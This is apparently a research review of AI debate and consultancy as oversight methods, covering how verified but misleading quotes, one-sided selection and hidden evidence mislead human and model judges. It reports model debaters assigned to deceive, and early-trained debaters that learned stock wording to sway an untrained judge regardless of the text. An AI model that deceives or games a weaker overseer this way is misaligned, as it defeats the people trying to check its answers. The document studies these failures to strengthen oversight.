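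The table has no row for genuine quotes that suggest something the text does not support, but such quotes may still have done harm. Suppose a dishonest debater quotes a sentence and the next sentence retracts it. If the honest debater fails to quote the next sentence, the loss goes in the top row. If the honest debater quotes it and the judge overlooks it, the loss counts as a missed argument. If the dishonest debater's quote fits what the judge already expected, the loss may count as a false intuition. In a consultancy, the loss would probably count among the 13 cases in which the judge couldn't get the key evidence. The tags mostly record who failed to correct the impression rather than what created it. They also leave out debates in which a quote fooled the judge for two rounds but the judge recovered.

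### Misleading quotes in the transcripts

Michael and colleagues published 16 transcripts with human debaters or consultants, six hand-picked and ten drawn at random. No dishonest debater in them quotes a view that the author argues against, though several transcripts come close in some respect.

The closest example is a randomly drawn consultancy in which the consultant was honest. The story is about the Thrid, a species whose rulers are by definition never wrong. The consultant introduced this as a custom and quoted the sentence "So no Thrid official ever made a mistake." Nothing inside the quote shows that this is Thrid doctrine rather than fact. Despite the introduction, the judge took it as fact and wondered whether the Thrid were just "a REALLY smart species that is hard to trick". The consultant then explained that people treat whatever the rulers say as true "even if it isn't", and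 the judge chose the correct answer with 89% confidence. A dishonest consultant would have had no reason to correct the misunderstanding.

In "The Avenger", a superhuman named Robert has killed Peter, and the question is what the killing shows about Robert. The correct answer is that he is logical but torn. The dishonest debater quoted Robert's description of himself from an earlier conversation, "I am a being of logic". The honest debater quoted the passage about the tear on his cheek at the killing. The judge then stopped, giving the wrong answer a 70% probability. Michael and colleagues rightly present this as stopping too soon, but the judge also gave more weight to Robert's earlier description of himself than to what the story later shows. They tagged only the first mistake.

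Other quotes stop just before the words that would correct the impression they give. In "Stalemate in Space", Evelyn is spying on Perat, a telepathic enemy commander, and the correct answer is that she has fooled him into trusting her. The dishonest debater quoted a sentence saying that she danced for Perat, who never took "his probe from her mind", which suggests he could see what she was really thinking. The next sentence of the story says the probe was not hard to elude while she danced, so the quote, like Darwin's sentence about the eye, is true but invites a false inference.

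The honest debater supplied the missing sentence in the second round, and the judge moved from 65% for the wrong answer to 75% for the correct one. But the honest debater had also falsely claimed that another woman shot Evelyn's father. The debate shifted to the shooting, and the judge ended at 99% for the wrong answer.

Something similar happened in "Jupiter's Joke", a story from the random sample. The dishonest debater quoted a scorpion queen's "An earthman?" to show that she hates humans. The honest debater restored the rest of the line, "Like Pard Hoskins?", which suggests that her quarrel is with one man. But the honest debater had misread where some stolen emeralds were, and admitted it. The judge treated the error as a lie and assigned 90% probability to the wrong answer.

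Michael and colleagues did not tell judges to punish lies, but found that judges usually turned sharply against a debater they caught in an obvious one. A trimmed quote is rarely an obvious lie, because every word in it comes from the story. In both of these debates, the honest side restored what the dishonest side had cut from its quote, then lost because of a false statement of its own.

The "Jupiter's Joke" judge also made the opposite mistake. Early on, the honest debater quoted a line saying that the scorpions are "not ferocious" if people leave them alone. The judge noticed that the line comes long before the hero meets any scorpions, guessed that another character had said it, and concluded that it was probably untrue. A judge should ask whose view a quote gives when the text is an essay, but in this case the quote matched the answer key.

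Debaters can exploit that kind of suspicion. The correct answer in the "Cosmic Yo-Yo" debate was that asteroids up to a certain size belong to whoever is on them, and the honest debater quoted a character saying so almost word for word. The dishonest debater replied that the character was lying. The judge asked twice for evidence, got none, and ended at 99% for the correct answer. In another randomly drawn debate, the dishonest debater's opening statement warned the judge to be "super skeptical" of any definitive quote from the other side, since it was "likely lacking context". The debater wrote this before seeing the other side's quotes. Anyone can claim that a quote is out of context, so the claim is weak evidence unless someone provides the context.

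A judge can sometimes get a quote's context by asking for it, even with no opposing debater to supply it. In a consultancy about "Muck Man", the dishonest consultant argued that people become "changelings", humans with altered bodies, mainly to gain superhuman powers, and quoted "advantages of changeling bodies were greater". The judge asked for the surrounding text. Several rounds later the consultant gave the start of the next sentence, "Unfortunately for planetary development companies", then skipped seven words and quoted the sentence after that. Each quote came with numbers showing its position in the story, so the judge could see the gap and demanded that the consultant fill it "COMPLETELY". The missing words were "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge, who had been at 75% for the wrong answer three rounds earlier, moved to 90% for the correct one. This took eight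 of the consultant's nine turns, and Michael and colleagues describe the success as atypical.

Seeing the context isn't always enough either. In the "Cool War" consultancy, the consultant presented the Russian agent's line about disturbances near the United States as a verified quote three times over 11 turns. The consultant also typed, as unverified text, the sentence in which the agent pockets the Cubans' invoice, and mentioned that the Cubans were later arrested. The judge had two pieces of the correct answer, but nobody said that the agent had planted the invoice in a stolen car. The judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

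### What recoding the debates could show

Michael and colleagues released their debates as a dataset, so other researchers could add the missing category. The transcripts give each quote's position in the story and the judge's probabilities after every round. A coder could read the text around each quote from a dishonest debater and record whether the story undercuts what the quote suggests. The coder could then record whether the honest debater supplied the missing lines, and how far the judge's probabilities moved before and after. Coders would need to work without seeing the verdicts, since a quote looks more misleading to someone who knows it persuaded the judge.

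This would give a first estimate of how often skilled debaters use such quotes and how often opponents answer them. The one-turn experiment could add more examples. Parrish and colleagues released 2,944 arguments, half of them for wrong answers, with an average of 2.4 quotes each, so there should be about 3,500 quotes in support of wrong answers. But the judges in that experiment could click through to the passage, so their verdicts are weaker evidence about judges who cannot.

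Recoding would be much weaker evidence about why judges went wrong. Dishonest debaters use a misleading quote when the story contains one, and questions about such stories may be harder anyway. The sample is also small. If coders found misleading quotes in 6 of the 24 lost debates (25%) and 20 of the 130 won ones (15%), the gap could easily be due to chance. Even if they found none in the 24 lost debates, the true share could be as high as 12%. Some debates also share a question, which reduces the effective sample size further.

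The debates cover only science fiction stories, which gave the dishonest debaters almost no quotes of views the author rejects. A near-zero count of such quotes would therefore be uninformative.

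## What debates between language models found

Language models write debates much faster than people, so experimenters can collect more verdicts and vary the debaters' skill. Khan and colleagues gathered 6,476 human judgments, 953 of them in a final test that compared debate with consultancy. That test is the best evidence so far on how often judges who depend on verified quotes reach the right answer. Other experiments add details about which quotes models choose and how much the surrounding arguments matter.

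### Accuracy with and without debaters

In the final test, every debater and consultant was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time. In each round, each one wrote 16 candidate arguments, and another copy, which could not see the story, picked the most persuasive. Twenty-one people judged the resulting arguments on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo also acted as a judge. For comparison, judges also answered questions without any help.

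| What the judge had | Model judge correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| Question and two answers only | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that read the whole story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about 60% of the gap between knowing nothing and having the text. Untimed human readers scored 89% on QuALITY's hard questions. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, so they expect people with the text to score above 89% on them.

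Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 debaters of varying skill. A model was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the models that won most often overall. Judges were therefore more accurate when they heard stronger debaters. Judges were less accurate when they heard more persuasive consultants, because picking the most persuasive arguments helped the dishonest consultant more than the honest one. Kenton and colleagues later also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller.

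These results fit Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. But the debates were about stories, which usually contain better material for the honest side. An essay that states a rejected view at length may contain equally good material for the dishonest side, and a selector that cannot see the essay has no basis for avoiding that material.

Khan and colleagues tried two ways of making human verdicts more reliable. In debates without judge questions, they set aside verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, which left 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those were correct. Combining several judges' verdicts on the same question raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Each judge had read a separately generated debate, so combining verdicts could make up for a debater's bad choice of quote in one debate as well as for one judge's mistake.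 It would help much less if an essay contained a quote so persuasive that every dishonest debater used it.

### The causes of wrong verdicts

Human judges got 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies wrong, 161 verdicts in total. For each wrong verdict, Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, then labelled the causes of the error. One verdict could get several labels. The published percentages are consistent with 57 wrong verdicts in debates and 104 in consultancies.

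| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side chose poor quotes | 67% | 13% |
| Correct answer was difficult to show with quotes | 26% | 5% |
| Honest side did not respond adequately to the opponent | 26% | – |
| Judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Story only implied the correct answer | 14% | 4% |
| Debate was hard to follow | 9% | 1% |
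| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 74% |
| Judge believed a dishonest consultant who had no plausible evidence | – | 14% |

Each remaining cause, such as clicking the wrong answer by accident, applied to at most 5% of the wrong verdicts in either column.

Honest debaters who chose quotes poorly had usually left out a line from the story that proved the correct answer or disproved something the opponent had said, and quoted a different line instead. The honest debater in the Tangier debate lost because it never quoted Paul's reply. Honest debaters also wasted space by repeating quotes from earlier rounds.

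In another published debate, the judge chose the correct answer with 85% confidence. The question was what Eddie and his neighbour Teena do on a hike, and the correct answer was that they look for uranium and have lunch. The dishonest debater argued that Eddie teaches Teena about isotopes on the hike, and quoted an explanation of a chain reaction that he actually gives at dinner. The honest debater pointed this out and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is, which shows that her mother was part of the conversation. This honest debater supported the correction with a quote, while the one who lost the other debate mostly asserted it, though two transcripts are too few to establish a rule.

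Like Michael and colleagues' tags, these labels do not show how often an accurate but misleading quote started the trouble.

Cases where quotes could hardly show the correct answer may be more common with essays. Some authors, like Swift, never explicitly reject the view they present, so an honest debater would have no short quote proving that they reject it. Others reject it over several pages of evidence, far more than a debater with 150 words a round can show a judge.

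In consultancies, judges mostly went wrong because they could not get the evidence they needed. Khan and colleagues write that dishonest consultants often picked quotes that plausibly supported their answer and avoided those that would disprove it. In one published example, the question is why nobody in a small town knows who Haron Gorka is. The correct answer is that he is a visitor from another star system, but the consultant argued that he was using a false name. The consultant quoted a post office worker who had never heard of him and a line showing that the police hadn't either.

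Both of the consultant's quotes are accurate, and both fit the correct answer just as well. The judge asked whether Gorka could be an alien using an alias. The consultant never quoted the story's line about "visiting every habitable star system from our home near Canopus", and the judge settled on the false name with 55% confidence. A judge in this position can't tell whether a consultant has no contrary evidence or is hiding it. Gorka's case is one-sided selection, since the story does not reject anything the consultant quoted.

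Khan and colleagues' dishonest debaters and consultants were probably less misleading than they could have been. Companies train chat models to be honest, and these models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, even when instructed not to. The consultants' prompt included the reminder that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty". When Khan and colleagues gave the dishonest debater separate tips on deception, it tended to admit that its answer was wrong, so they went back to using the same prompt for both sides. A model without this tendency might search a text much more deliberately for misleading quotes.

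### Quotes without arguments

If real quotes generally mislead judges, judges who see only quotes should do badly. Khan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4-Turbo as debater, consultant and judge. Debaters could only quote the story in one condition, only argue in another, and do both in a third, as in the main experiment.

The judge was most accurate with quotes alone, less accurate with quotes and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone, in both debate and consultancy. Khan and colleagues explain that a dishonest debater can lie more easily without quotes, and that any free text helps the dishonest side even when quotes accompany it. They kept the combination for their main tests because people find it more natural to read. Parrish and colleagues' one-turn experiment with human judges is weak evidence in the same direction, although those judges could also look at the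 passage.

On these stories, the selected quotes helped the judge more than the debaters' explanations of them did, which counts against the worry that quotes generally mislead judges. Kenton and colleagues see this result as a drawback of using QuALITY to test debate, because it suggests that most of the benefit comes from the quote check. People who supervise very capable AI systems may have no such check.

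The result may not hold for quotes of views the author rejects. The wrong answer seldom appears outright in a story. Eddie's remarks on chain reactions do not mention a hike, so they would hardly support the wrong answer without the dishonest debater's explanation. But a quote saying that "rent control empties a city of flats" supports the wrong answer without any explanation, so removing the arguments would weaken the dishonest debater's case very little.

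The honest debater could lose more often. Suppose the honest debater quotes a later sentence from the essay, "the number of flats has grown". The judge now has two conflicting sentences and no way to tell which one gives the author's view. If the debaters can argue, the honest one can explain that the first sentence states what critics believe. But the dishonest debater can say the same about the second sentence, and the judge can't check either claim without further quotes.

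A judge would need no explanation if the quote included the rejection marker. "Critics say that rent control empties a city of flats. Yet this is wrong" is only 14 words long. Quotes alone may therefore work well on essays where the marker is next to the rejected view, provided that the honest debater picks the right lines. When the marker is four pages away, someone has to explain that "the case I have just set out" refers to the sentence about empty flats. Explanation should matter most in those essays, but Khan and colleagues' comparison does not estimate how much.

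### How training and instructions change quoting

In Khan and colleagues' experiments, stronger debaters within a model family used more verified quotes, and stronger debaters generally chose longer ones. Weaker debaters more often made up or garbled quotes. As models improve, there are fewer made-up quotes for the quote check to catch, and the choice among genuine quotes matters more.

Two research groups trained models to win debates. Ansh Radhakrishnan of Anthropic described one such experiment in a 2023 research update. Two copies of Claude 2 each wrote a single argument about a QuALITY text without seeing the other's. Training rewarded each copy according to how strongly a judge model preferred its answer. The judge was trained at the same time, using the correct answers. On 500 questions kept out of training, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. Another judge, which saw only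 the question and the two answers, stayed at about 67%.

The debaters could quote as much as they liked. Radhakrishnan would have added a penalty if they had started copying whole passages, but the amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant. In early runs, before the judge had any training, the debaters learned to say that the correct answer might look right at first glance but that a closer look favoured the wrong one. This wording persuaded the judge whatever the text said. Training the judge alongside the debaters solved the problem.

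*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* describes an experiment with Llama 3 8B, a small open model. The model was first trained to imitate earlier debates, then to debate against itself, with rewards for speeches that raised the judge's confidence in its answer. After this second stage, its speeches contained 96% more quoted words, and the judge's accuracy was four percentage points higher. Consultants, which argue without an opponent, used 70% fewer quotes after the same training, although this trend was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speech repeated the first. Facing an opponent therefore seems to encourage a model to quote evidence.

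The reward depended on the judge's confidence, so a persuasive quote earned the same reward whether or not it gave a fair impression of the story. The additional quotes were therefore not necessarily more representative, though the rise in accuracy suggests that they were useful on balance. A model trained on essays full of views their authors reject could learn to look for those views, but a model trained on stories has little opportunity to do so.

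Small changes in the instructions can also affect what models quote. Kenton and colleagues adapted Khan and colleagues' prompts, replacing "quote" with "passage". With the old wording, models kept choosing lines of dialogue from the stories, and found nothing to quote in articles that had no characters. An author may not share the views expressed in dialogue. A debater that takes "quote" to mean speech might choose the words of people an essayist cites over the essayist's own, including those of opponents the essayist goes on to refute. To compare misleading quotes across experiments, researchers would need to use the same wording in each.

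One of Anthropic's published transcripts shows that quotes which pass the check can support a false belief. Blote, a character who wants a time machine, lets a man called Dan direct him to a building. The question is where Dan takes him, and the correct answer is a prison. The debater arguing for a time machine factory quoted Dan reading "Time, Incorporated; local branch office" from a directory and Blote exclaiming "Ah, this must be the assembly area". Both quotes passed the check, although Blote is wrong about where he is.

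The honest debater argued that Dan had only pretended there was a factory, and quoted a passage that mentions a barred door and includes the words "This is where they do time". The program marked this quote as unverified, possibly because of a harmless copying error, which its check was strict enough to reject. The judge therefore saw Blote's mistaken words marked as verified, while the best evidence for the correct answer was marked as unverified. This comes close to a quote of a view the author rejects, except that the story's events, rather than an author's argument, show that Blote's belief is false.

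### How much replies add

The self-play study also compared debate with three kinds of consultancy, to separate the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of letting them answer each other.

| Procedure | What the judge received | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's speeches | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's speeches separately, with the two judgments averaged | 72% |
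| Double consultancy | Both sides' speeches together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
| Debate | Both sides' speeches, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Seven of the nine percentage points of difference in judge accuracy between single consultancy and debate appeared without any replies. The judge was as accurate after one-turn debates, which left no room for replies, as after two-turn debates. The experimenters conclude that either the models did not refute each other properly or the judge made little use of their refutations.

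Kenton and colleagues also found no significant change when they cut debates from three rounds to one. Khan and colleagues found no gain from extra rounds with a strong model judge, and a weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did worse after the second round. Their human judges were no more accurate when they could comment between rounds than when they read a finished debate. This is surprising, since a judge who can ask questions can ask for the sentences around a quote.

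On these texts, judges seem to decide mainly on the evidence each side presents at the start. That works if the honest side usually opens with better evidence. A quote of a view the author rejects could make the openings look equally strong, and an honest debater who has not yet seen that quote may have no reason to quote the words that reject the view. Replies might matter more in such debates than they did here.

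Kenton and colleagues also let a model choose which answer to defend. On tasks with a source text, it chose the correct answer 88% of the time. When it chose the wrong answer, a judge who heard only that model usually accepted it, while a judge who also heard an opponent noticed the mistake much more often. A model that misreads an essay could quote a rejected view as if it were the author's own, so an opponent may be useful even without any intent to deceive.

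### A newer study on code and logic

The debate experiments described so far used models from 2023 and 2024. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with no source text. One model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see both the problem and the solution.

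Elasky and colleagues chose this design partly because of the earlier results on QuALITY. Debate helps less when the judge can read the passage, so some of its benefit on hidden texts may come from finding evidence for the judge rather than from helping the judge check an argument. They wanted to know whether a critic helps the judge check arguments.

Debate raised judges' macro-F1 scores by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, compared with a consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution. It made no measurable difference for the other two pairs. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. Removing the replies made no measurable difference either, which matches the results on hidden texts.

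Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the judge tended to summarize the objections as testimony and checked much less once a critic was involved. Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

If the hypothesis holds more widely, judges are at a disadvantage when the text is hidden from them. A judge can trace what a computer program does, but a judge who can't see an essay can't check a debater's statement that its author goes on to reject a quoted view. Unless a debater quotes the rejection, the judge has to treat that statement as testimony. Newer models may be better judges than GPT-4-Turbo was, but they would have no more evidence on this point.

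Elasky and colleagues also describe two studies from 2025. Engels and colleagues compared debate with three other games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in skill, but all the rates fell as the stronger system improved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked on the theory of debates in which a dishonest side makes an argument too complicated for the judge to check. A quote from an essay poses a simpler problem, because the judge may understand it and still not know whose view it is.

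### Few of the texts argue against anything

None of these experiments set out to test quotes of views the author rejects, and their source texts contained few such quotes. Khan and colleagues drew their main questions from science fiction, as Michael and colleagues had before them. The self-play study used QuALITY's hard questions and described the texts as short stories.

Anthropic's experiment included some non-fiction. Radhakrishnan picked 500 test questions at random from QuALITY, where 18% of the hard questions concern non-fiction. If the test questions had the same mix, about 90 of them concerned non-fiction. The update reports a single accuracy for all 500, with no separate figure for non-fiction.

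One of those articles, which appears in a published transcript, discusses how a president could conduct a secret affair. The question was which plan would be the most foolproof, and the correct answer involves an aide's adjoining hotel room. The dishonest debater, who had to argue for getting the wife's permission, quoted the article's warnings that Secret Service agents might see through the hotel plan and that any affair would be "extremely risky". The author believes those warnings, so the debater was quoting one-sidedly from the author's own views. Both debaters quoted the sentence about the risk.

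Kenton and colleagues used two sources besides QuALITY. One was a set of Wikipedia articles with yes-or-no questions, mostly about facts that a model may already know. The other was experts' explanations of the answers to difficult science questions. An expert may mention a tempting wrong answer in order to rule it out, so these explanations are the most likely place in any of the experiments to find quotes of views the author rejects. However, the 24 misjudged debates that Kenton and colleagues chose to read through were about logic puzzles and common misconceptions, which had no source text.

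These texts rarely contain quotes of views the author rejects, so high average accuracy on them is weak evidence of how judges handle such quotes. Each question makes up about 2% of Khan and colleagues' 47-question final test. If one question had given the dishonest side such a quote, and it had fooled every judge, overall accuracy in debate would still have been close to 88%.

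## Whether the opposing debater can correct the quote

An honest debater can answer a rejected-view quote by quoting the words that reject it, such as "Yet this is wrong" in the essay on rent control. For this to work, six things have to be true:

1. The text contains a rejection that a debater can quote.
2. The honest debater finds it.
3. It fits within the length limit.
4. The debate lasts long enough for the honest debater to use it.
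5. The judge sees how the two quotes relate.
6. The judge gives the rejection more weight than the quote it answers.

### Finding the rejection and fitting it in

Most authors who set out an opposing view say somewhere that they disagree with it, and the honest debater can quote that statement. When a text has no such statement, as with some ironic texts, the honest debater can only quote something the author does believe and leave the judge to work out how the two quotes relate.

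It's less certain that the honest debater will find the rejection, since poor choice of quotes was the most common cause of wrong verdicts in Khan and colleagues' debates. Those debaters had to pick the best lines from a whole story, though. A debater answering a quote of a rejected view can look up the quote and read on, which should be much easier. Even so, the honest debater in the Tangier debate never quoted the line directly after the opponent's quote.

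The way Khan and colleagues selected arguments may not have helped debaters correct misleading quotes. The model that chose among a debater's drafts read each one next to a stock reply: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." In the opening round, a draft therefore got no credit for countering a misleading quote that the real opponent was about to use.

Better instructions might make honest debaters look for the passages that show a quote is misleading. In the second round, the prompts in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) require debaters to list the biggest flaws in their opponent's argument and identify reference sources that can counter it. For debates about essays, experimenters could add an instruction to look up every opposing quote and read the text around it, but nobody has tested this.

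The opposing debater usually has room to quote the author's rejection of the view. Michael and colleagues allow a debater to quote 250 characters per turn, and "Critics say that rent control empties a city of flats. Yet this is wrong" takes up 72. If the rejection comes four pages later, the debater can still quote it, but not everything in between. At 2,000 characters a page, that text would take 32 turns to quote.

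Corrections take more space than the quotes they answer. The misleading quote about rent control has 36 characters, and its correction has 72. A dishonest debater could fit six such quotes into one turn, and an honest debater could answer only three of them. The honest debater also needs space for their own evidence. One good correction may make the judge doubt the other five quotes, but it may not if the judge sees every quote marked as verified.

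### Replying in time

A judge who stops early may never see the correction. Debates between humans in Michael and colleagues' experiment lasted 2.7 rounds on average. In a third of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after switching sides. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in either case, which would give the honest debater a chance to answer whatever just persuaded them.

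Letting the debaters decide when to stop doesn't solve the problem. Pilot debates continued until both sides agreed to stop, and they often ended too early because the honest debater overestimated how strong their case looked to the judge. A debater who has read the whole essay can easily forget that the judge doesn't know the author goes on to reject the quoted view.

A fixed number of rounds guarantees a reply to the opening statements but not to a quote that a debater saves for the end. In Khan and colleagues' three-round debates, both sides write the last round at the same time, so neither can answer a new quote from the other. In Michael and colleagues' later rounds, debater A writes before debater B, so A cannot answer a new quote from B if the judge then ends the debate. A rule could limit the final round to quotes that have already appeared and the text around them. This would do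 little harm, though it would also stop an honest debater from using a good quote found late.

The comparisons of debates with and without replies offer little evidence that replies change verdicts. Khan and colleagues report a more hopeful result. As the rounds went on, the model that selected arguments rated the honest debater as more persuasive and the dishonest one as less so, although the judge did not become more accurate.

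Weak replies may be part of the reason. On a scale of 1 to 5, human judges gave GPT-4 debaters 1.6 and human debaters 2.5 for how well they engaged with their opponent's arguments. More than a third of the text GPT-4 quoted in debates repeated earlier quotes. Newer models should be able to reply better, and a quote of a view the author rejects gives them something specific to reply to.

### Changing the judge's mind

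A judge who sees the correction may still stick with a first impression. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. People chose between two statements about a little-known technology, read a three-round debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the topic in general. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

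So an opponent can sometimes talk people out of a false belief. But more than 40% of the judges were still wrong afterwards, and the debates involved no hidden text or verified quotes. Judges may find it easier to give up a belief they got from a quote they just read than one they held before the debate. They may also find it harder, because they have seen the evidence for it in the author's own words.

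Results for model judges were less consistent. When Carro and colleagues gave the models no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Neither is a current model, so these figures are weak evidence of how the best judges would now respond.

The content of the correction probably matters too. In the model pairs where Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic had given them something concrete to check, such as an input that made a program fail. A debater who only says "My opponent is quoting out of context" gives the judge nothing to check, but a quote that includes both the claim and "Yet this is wrong" is about as concrete as evidence from an essay can be.

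### A rough calculation

Several fairly reliable steps can still make an unreliable chain. Suppose that the text contains a quotable rejection with probability 0.9, that the honest debater finds and quotes it with probability 0.8, that the judge sees how the quotes relate with probability 0.9, and that the judge then gives the rejection more weight with probability 0.85. These numbers are invented. If the steps are independent, and space and time are never a problem, the correction succeeds with probability

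0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.55.

This isn't the judge's accuracy. A judge may distrust the misleading quote without any correction, or reach the right answer because of other evidence.

The steps are probably not independent either, because they all depend on the text. A rejection in the next sentence is easier to find, easier to understand and harder to dismiss than one four pages later. Suppose half of the texts are easy, with step probabilities of 1, 0.95, 1 and 0.95, and half are hard, with 0.8, 0.65, 0.8 and 0.75. The average for each step is the same as before, but correction now succeeds about 90% of the time on easy texts and 31% on hard ones, or 61% overall.

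The overall figure is better than under independence, but it may overstate how well correction works against a capable opponent, because it averages over randomly chosen passages, whereas dishonest debaters choose which passage to quote. If an essay states several views that its author rejects, a skilled dishonest debater will pick the one whose rejection is furthest away or least explicit, so the 31% may be closer to what happens in practice.

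### When two verified quotes conflict

The hardest case is when the honest debater quotes the author's rejection and the dishonest debater explains it away. Suppose the dishonest debater has quoted "rent control empties a city of flats", and the honest debater responds with a line from four pages later, "the number of flats has grown". The dishonest debater replies that the author opposes rent control and is only conceding in passing that one figure points the other way. The honest debater says that the author supports rent control and was only setting out the critics' case in the first quote. The software has verified both quotes, and both accounts fit them.

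The honest debater can quote more of the later sentence: "The case I have just set out fails, because the number of flats has grown." This rules out reading the sentence as a passing concession, but the dishonest debater can now claim that "the case" refers to some other argument in the intervening pages, which the judge hasn't seen.

Published transcripts show that the judge gains little when debaters only argue about what a quote means. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a debate about why a family is travelling together. One debater quotes Reba's plan to have "all the babies we want" as proof that they are colonists, and the other quotes Grampa on his hundred million dollars as proof that they want money. Each then accuses the other of misinterpreting the character's words. Michael and colleagues also ran the "Cool War" question with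 two GPT-4 debaters, who both used Pashkov's line about disturbances near the United States but disagreed about what it showed. After several rounds, the judge called the debate "circular" and stopped, having moved from 60% to 65% for the correct answer.

More of the text can help the judge choose between conflicting quotes. The order of the quotes is the easiest evidence to use, because authors often describe the other side before answering it. In the human debate about "The Cool War", the judge gave order as a reason for the correct verdict, writing that "all of A's ev postdates B's". But order can also mislead. "The Avenger" opens with Robert killing Peter and then goes back in time. The honest debater's quote about the tear on Robert's cheek describes the later event but comes near the start of the text, and the judge complained that this side seemed "reliant on early information". The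 same problem arises in essays that state the author's view first and deal with objections afterwards.

Section headings are better evidence when a text has them. A heading such as "What the critics say" uses few characters and is hard to explain away. The honest debater must also show that the misleading quote belongs to that section, so the judge needs to know where the quote, the heading and the next heading occur. Michael and colleagues' position numbers would show this. But many essays have no headings, or only uninformative ones.

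The author's conclusion is probably the best single tie-breaker. The judge can ask both debaters to quote the author's final statement on the question. If the essay ends with a clear verdict, only the honest debater can quote a final statement that supports their side. In the "Cool War" consultancy, the judge asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story and learned nothing about Pashkov's motive, but essays are more likely than spy stories to end by answering the question.

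However, the conclusion may answer a slightly different question. "Cities should keep rent control" shows that the author supports the policy, but the author might still believe that it reduces the number of flats and accept this because tenants gain more in other ways. If the question is about the number of flats, the judge still needs a line that addresses it.

If nothing breaks the tie, the judge should finish close to 50%. The scoring rule in Michael and colleagues allows for this by penalizing a confident mistake much more than an uncertain answer. But their judges were still overconfident when they gave an answer a probability above 90%.

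### Consultancy has no one to supply the reply

In a consultancy, a dishonest consultant who quotes a view the author rejects has an incentive to leave out the rejection. No one else has read the text, so the judge can learn of the rejection only by asking the consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as this judge, so the problem isn't limited to experiments.

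Model judges may accept claims too readily to question a quote. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time before the experimenters trained it as a judge, although the consultant was right only half the time.

The participants in Michael and colleagues' experiment recommended that judges ask the consultant to expand specific quotes, identified by line number, and to provide parts of the story not yet covered, even parts chosen at random. They were less confident about asking for evidence for the other answer, because a dishonest consultant can say that there isn't any. A request for the two sentences after a quote is harder to dodge, because the judge knows that they exist and can see whether the consultant has provided them. The judge in the "Muck Man" consultancy eventually got the missing words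 this way.

Longer questioning can make a judge doubt even an honest consultant. Khan and colleagues found that model judges became more accurate as consultancies went on for up to six rounds, possibly because asking questions made them less inclined to agree. But correct consultants also became less persuasive. A judge also can't be sure of having asked enough questions. After questioning an honest consultant, one human judge was 98% confident in the correct answer but wrote that "for all i know key ev could have been left out".

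### Changes to the procedure

Experimenters could make correction easier, or make it depend less on the honest debater. Few of the possible changes have had a proper trial.

| Change | Cost | Main weakness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software shows the sentences around each quote | More for the judge to read | Misses a distant rejection | No comparison with and without it |
| The judge's screen lists quotes in text order | Almost none | Order doesn't show who holds a view | Michael and colleagues used it but did not compare it with another display |
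| A debater can extend the opponent's quote for free | Some extra text | The honest debater has to notice the problem | Debaters have done it within their normal limits; free extension is untested |
| Debaters must say who holds each quoted view | A few words per quote | A dishonest debater can lie | Untested |
| The judge must ask whether the author agrees | One question | The answer may be only another assertion | Untested; open-ended questions did not improve accuracy in Khan and colleagues' debates |

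Of these changes, only showing the surrounding sentences would expose a nearby rejection without help from anyone who has read the text, so it would also work in consultancy. If a 900-word debate contains ten quotes and the software adds a 20-word sentence on each side of every quote, the judge has 400 more words to read. The dishonest debater can adapt by quoting from the middle of a long description of a view the author rejects, where the added sentences would strengthen the misleading impression. Parrish and colleagues gave judges this context through clickable quotes, but no group saw the same quotes without it.

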